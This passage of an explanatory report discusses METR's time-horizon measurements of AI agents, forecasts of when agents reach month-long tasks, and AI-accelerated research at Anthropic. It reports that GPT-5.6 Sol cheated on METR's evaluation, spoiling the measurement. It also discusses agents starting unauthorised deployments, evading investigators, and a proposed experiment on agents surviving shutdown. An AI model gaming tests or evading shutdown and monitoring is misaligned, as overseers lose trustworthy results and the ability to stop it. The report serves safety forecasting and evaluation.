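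The 20 hours were METR's estimate of the most that agents might achieve. METR said only that the level at which they would become dangerous was higher.

### Whether later models passed the thresholds

Within a year, the longest time horizon was about twice METR's upper bound. Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon of at least 16 hours exceeded METR's worst-case projection for April 2026, although that projection was for OpenAI's models, not Anthropic's. GPT-6 Astra later reached a time horizon of about a working week, according to the report that Faisal cites.

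This undermines METR's 2025 argument but doesn't show that the opposite is true. An agent that fails at 20-hour software tasks probably can't do something much harder, such as hiding from investigators for weeks, but one that succeeds at them might still be unable to hide.

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but could not get a time horizon it trusted because the model cheated. METR still judged from other evidence that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy.

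On rogue replication, METR's May assessment of four AI companies found that agents could start small unauthorised deployments but probably could not sustain them against an investigation (reported in Wiblin, 2026).

AI research may be closer to its threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that AI might already be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast, but calls the figure very uncertain. METR has not said that any model has passed this threshold.

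METR has since broadened its approach. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining three things at each developer: what its internal incidents and training suggest about its models' alignment, whether its agents could get away with serious harm, and how much automation is speeding up its progress. Whether agents could get away with serious harm depends on the developer's monitoring as well as the agents' skill, so it can't be judged from a time horizon alone.

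### Extending the trend to a working month

The original METR paper looked ahead to agents that could do month-long projects. A working month is about 167 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours in April 2026. The number of doublings between the two is:

log₂(167/16) = 3.4

Multiplying this by the doubling time gives the number of months to add to April 2026. The last column of the table assumes that time horizons are 33 times shorter on real work than on benchmarks. This is the smaller of the two gaps Naam found in AI companies' internal data.

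| Doubling time | Date of a 167-hour time horizon | Date with a 33-fold discount |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months (low end of METR's latest interval) | November 2026 | October 2027 |
| 3.6 months (METR's latest estimate) | April 2027 | October 2028 |
| 4.9 months (high end of the interval) | September 2027 | September 2029 |
| 7 months (METR's original estimate) | Spring 2028 | Spring 2031 |

The earliest date has already passed, and METR has not reported a reliable time horizon close to a working month. Companies may have stronger unreleased models.

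The date depends about as much on the starting time horizon as on the growth rate. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon would reach a working month in about August 2027 starting from the low end, or in October 2026 starting from the high end. The possible bias in human task times that ErnestScribbler examined could move the date by another four months either way.

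METR's naive projection puts the time horizon at 200 hours in July 2027, which implies a doubling time of about four months from 16 hours in April 2026. A 3.6-month doubling time from the same starting point gives May 2027. The agreement between these dates adds little confidence because both extend the same trend.

The 33-fold discount (about five doublings, or 18 months at the 3.6-month rate) is rough, because Naam compared 80% time horizons and the table uses 50% ones. It also assumes that agents improve equally fast at real work and on benchmarks. If time horizons on real work doubled every five months, as OpenAI's internal success rates suggest, the date would move from October 2028 to October 2029.

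### The missing number of hours

All these dates depend on the choice of a working month as the threshold. If an agent became impossible to stop at a time horizon of 40 hours, the critical date at the 3.6-month rate would be September 2026. If the threshold were a working year of 2,000 hours, the date would be May 2028. This change in threshold moves the date by 20 months, more than the full interval for the growth rate moves it in the table's middle column.

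No published research establishes the time horizon at which the ability to shut AI systems down becomes critical. Palisade's warning about agents that can replicate and carry out long-term plans and METR's thresholds both describe abilities rather than hours. The closest figure is the 20-hour bound, but that is a level METR considered safe under the conditions of late 2025.

There may be no single time-horizon threshold, since agents with equal 50% time horizons can differ in how reliable they are. The threshold may also depend on monitoring, since the same agent might succeed against a company that reads its logs once a month but fail against one whose software immediately blocks suspicious actions.

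Researchers could look for the risk threshold by having agents of different abilities try to survive a shutdown in a sealed environment while people hunt for them. Suppose agents with ten-hour time horizons never succeeded, but those with 40-hour time horizons succeeded in a fifth of the trials. The results would link time horizons to the ability to survive a shutdown, at least in that environment and against that team of defenders. Without such a link, researchers can forecast when agents might be able to do month-long software tasks, but not when people will lose the ability to stop them.

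### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasts of the time horizons themselves have erred in both directions. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that AI models would reach by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest measured horizon, about five hours, and the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by December. Cotra set the median forecast higher, at 24 hours, because growth might have sped up. The 20th percentile was 15 hours and the 80th was 40.

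Within weeks, METR's estimate of a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 made this forecast look too low. In March, Cotra guessed that agents' time horizons on tasks like METR's would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if horizons that long could still be measured.

The time horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra in November, roughly 40 hours, is at the top of Cotra's January range and well below the March guess. METR could still publish a longer time horizon before the end of the year. On the figures so far, the January median was too low by a factor of 1.7, and the March guess was too high by a factor of at least 2.5. At the latest doubling time, these errors equal about three and five months of progress respectively, which is a reasonable record for a quantity growing so quickly.

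The March revision also shows the risk of relying on one new model, because Barry's correction for errors in task length later cut the 12-hour estimate by more than a third.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* made a larger jump, predicting a time horizon of 87 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Part of its evidence was that the model had completed two of three research tasks that Anthropic thought would take an expert more than 40 hours. The upper end of METR's interval for the model was well below 87 hours, but METR's tasks could not reliably measure such long time horizons.

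Forecasters have also underestimated AI's effect on research. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published new forecasts of how much AI would speed up AI progress. The most aggressive version of its model gave less than a 4% chance of at least a 1.7-fold speedup by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI progress has probably already sped up that much.

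### How AI-accelerated research could bend the trend

A straight-line forecast on METR's chart holds only if time horizons keep doubling at the same rate. If agents do more of the research that improves the next agents, each doubling could take less time than the one before.

METR investigated this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They mainly relied on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

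METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why doubling the rate of progress would require a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. AI improves through more computing power and better methods. If each normally contributes half of the progress and only the methods speed up, they would have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2).

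Better methods in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter equally:

Rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power for experiments stays the same, tripling the rate of progress in methods takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range for this speed-up is roughly two to three times, which would require four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that the labour needed might now be about ten times as much. Anthropic staff informally reported an increase of about twelvefold.

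The effect on METR's trend would be small at first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first doubling after April 2026 takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The 3.4 doublings to a working month would then take 10.8 months, compared with 12.2 at a constant pace. With the 33-fold discount, the 8.4 doublings would take 21 months instead of 30. Acceleration of this kind therefore matters much more to people who think agents become dangerous at very long time horizons.

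METR's trend probably already includes some of the acceleration. Anthropic's progress had sped up since October 2025, so measurements from 2026 should partly reflect it. Halving the 3.6-month doubling time because of METR's assessment would count some of the acceleration twice.

Lifland and colleagues cite METR's assessment as the biggest reason for their new forecasts. They now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. By their definition, this means roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

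Their separate methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest is the median from their existing model, using only the simulations that matched the acceleration at Anthropic. The latest comes from extending the trend in staff's self-reported productivity. These dates concern how well AI can do research, so they do not directly forecast when people would lose control of it.

### The sceptics' case

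Much of the evidence for faster progress comes from tasks with clear answers. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and said researchers need to do much more work to understand the models' abilities. If choosing good research directions remains hard for AI, the need for human judgement could limit the pace of progress even as agents do more of the coding.

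Anthropic's results also may not be typical of the industry. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that the company tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than others. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration is not real. Across METR's analyses, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

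In the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* listed other possible causes of a sudden improvement at Anthropic. The company might have caught up with its competitors. It might also have made an unusually large increase in training compute, which would bring future progress forward without making later progress faster. METR found that faster growth in computing power did not account for the acceleration, which weakens the second explanation. The catch-up explanation fits the lower figure for all developers better.

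METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders therefore can't check that evidence, and the assessment adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Cotra and the AI Futures Project both rely on the assessment, so their forecasts do not independently confirm it.

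These objections cast more doubt on the size of the acceleration than on its existence. They give good reason to doubt precise dates in 2027, but most of METR's estimates still show faster progress than before.

### Anthropic's threshold for the pace of progress

Anthropic's safety policy uses the speed and cause of progress, rather than a time horizon, to determine when AI-accelerated research becomes a serious concern. According to Cotra, the version that took effect in July 2026 sets two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating that research.

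The threshold still matters for shutdown because, at twice the pace, safety staff would have about half as long to prepare for each new generation of agents.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra read METR's findings as evidence that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.
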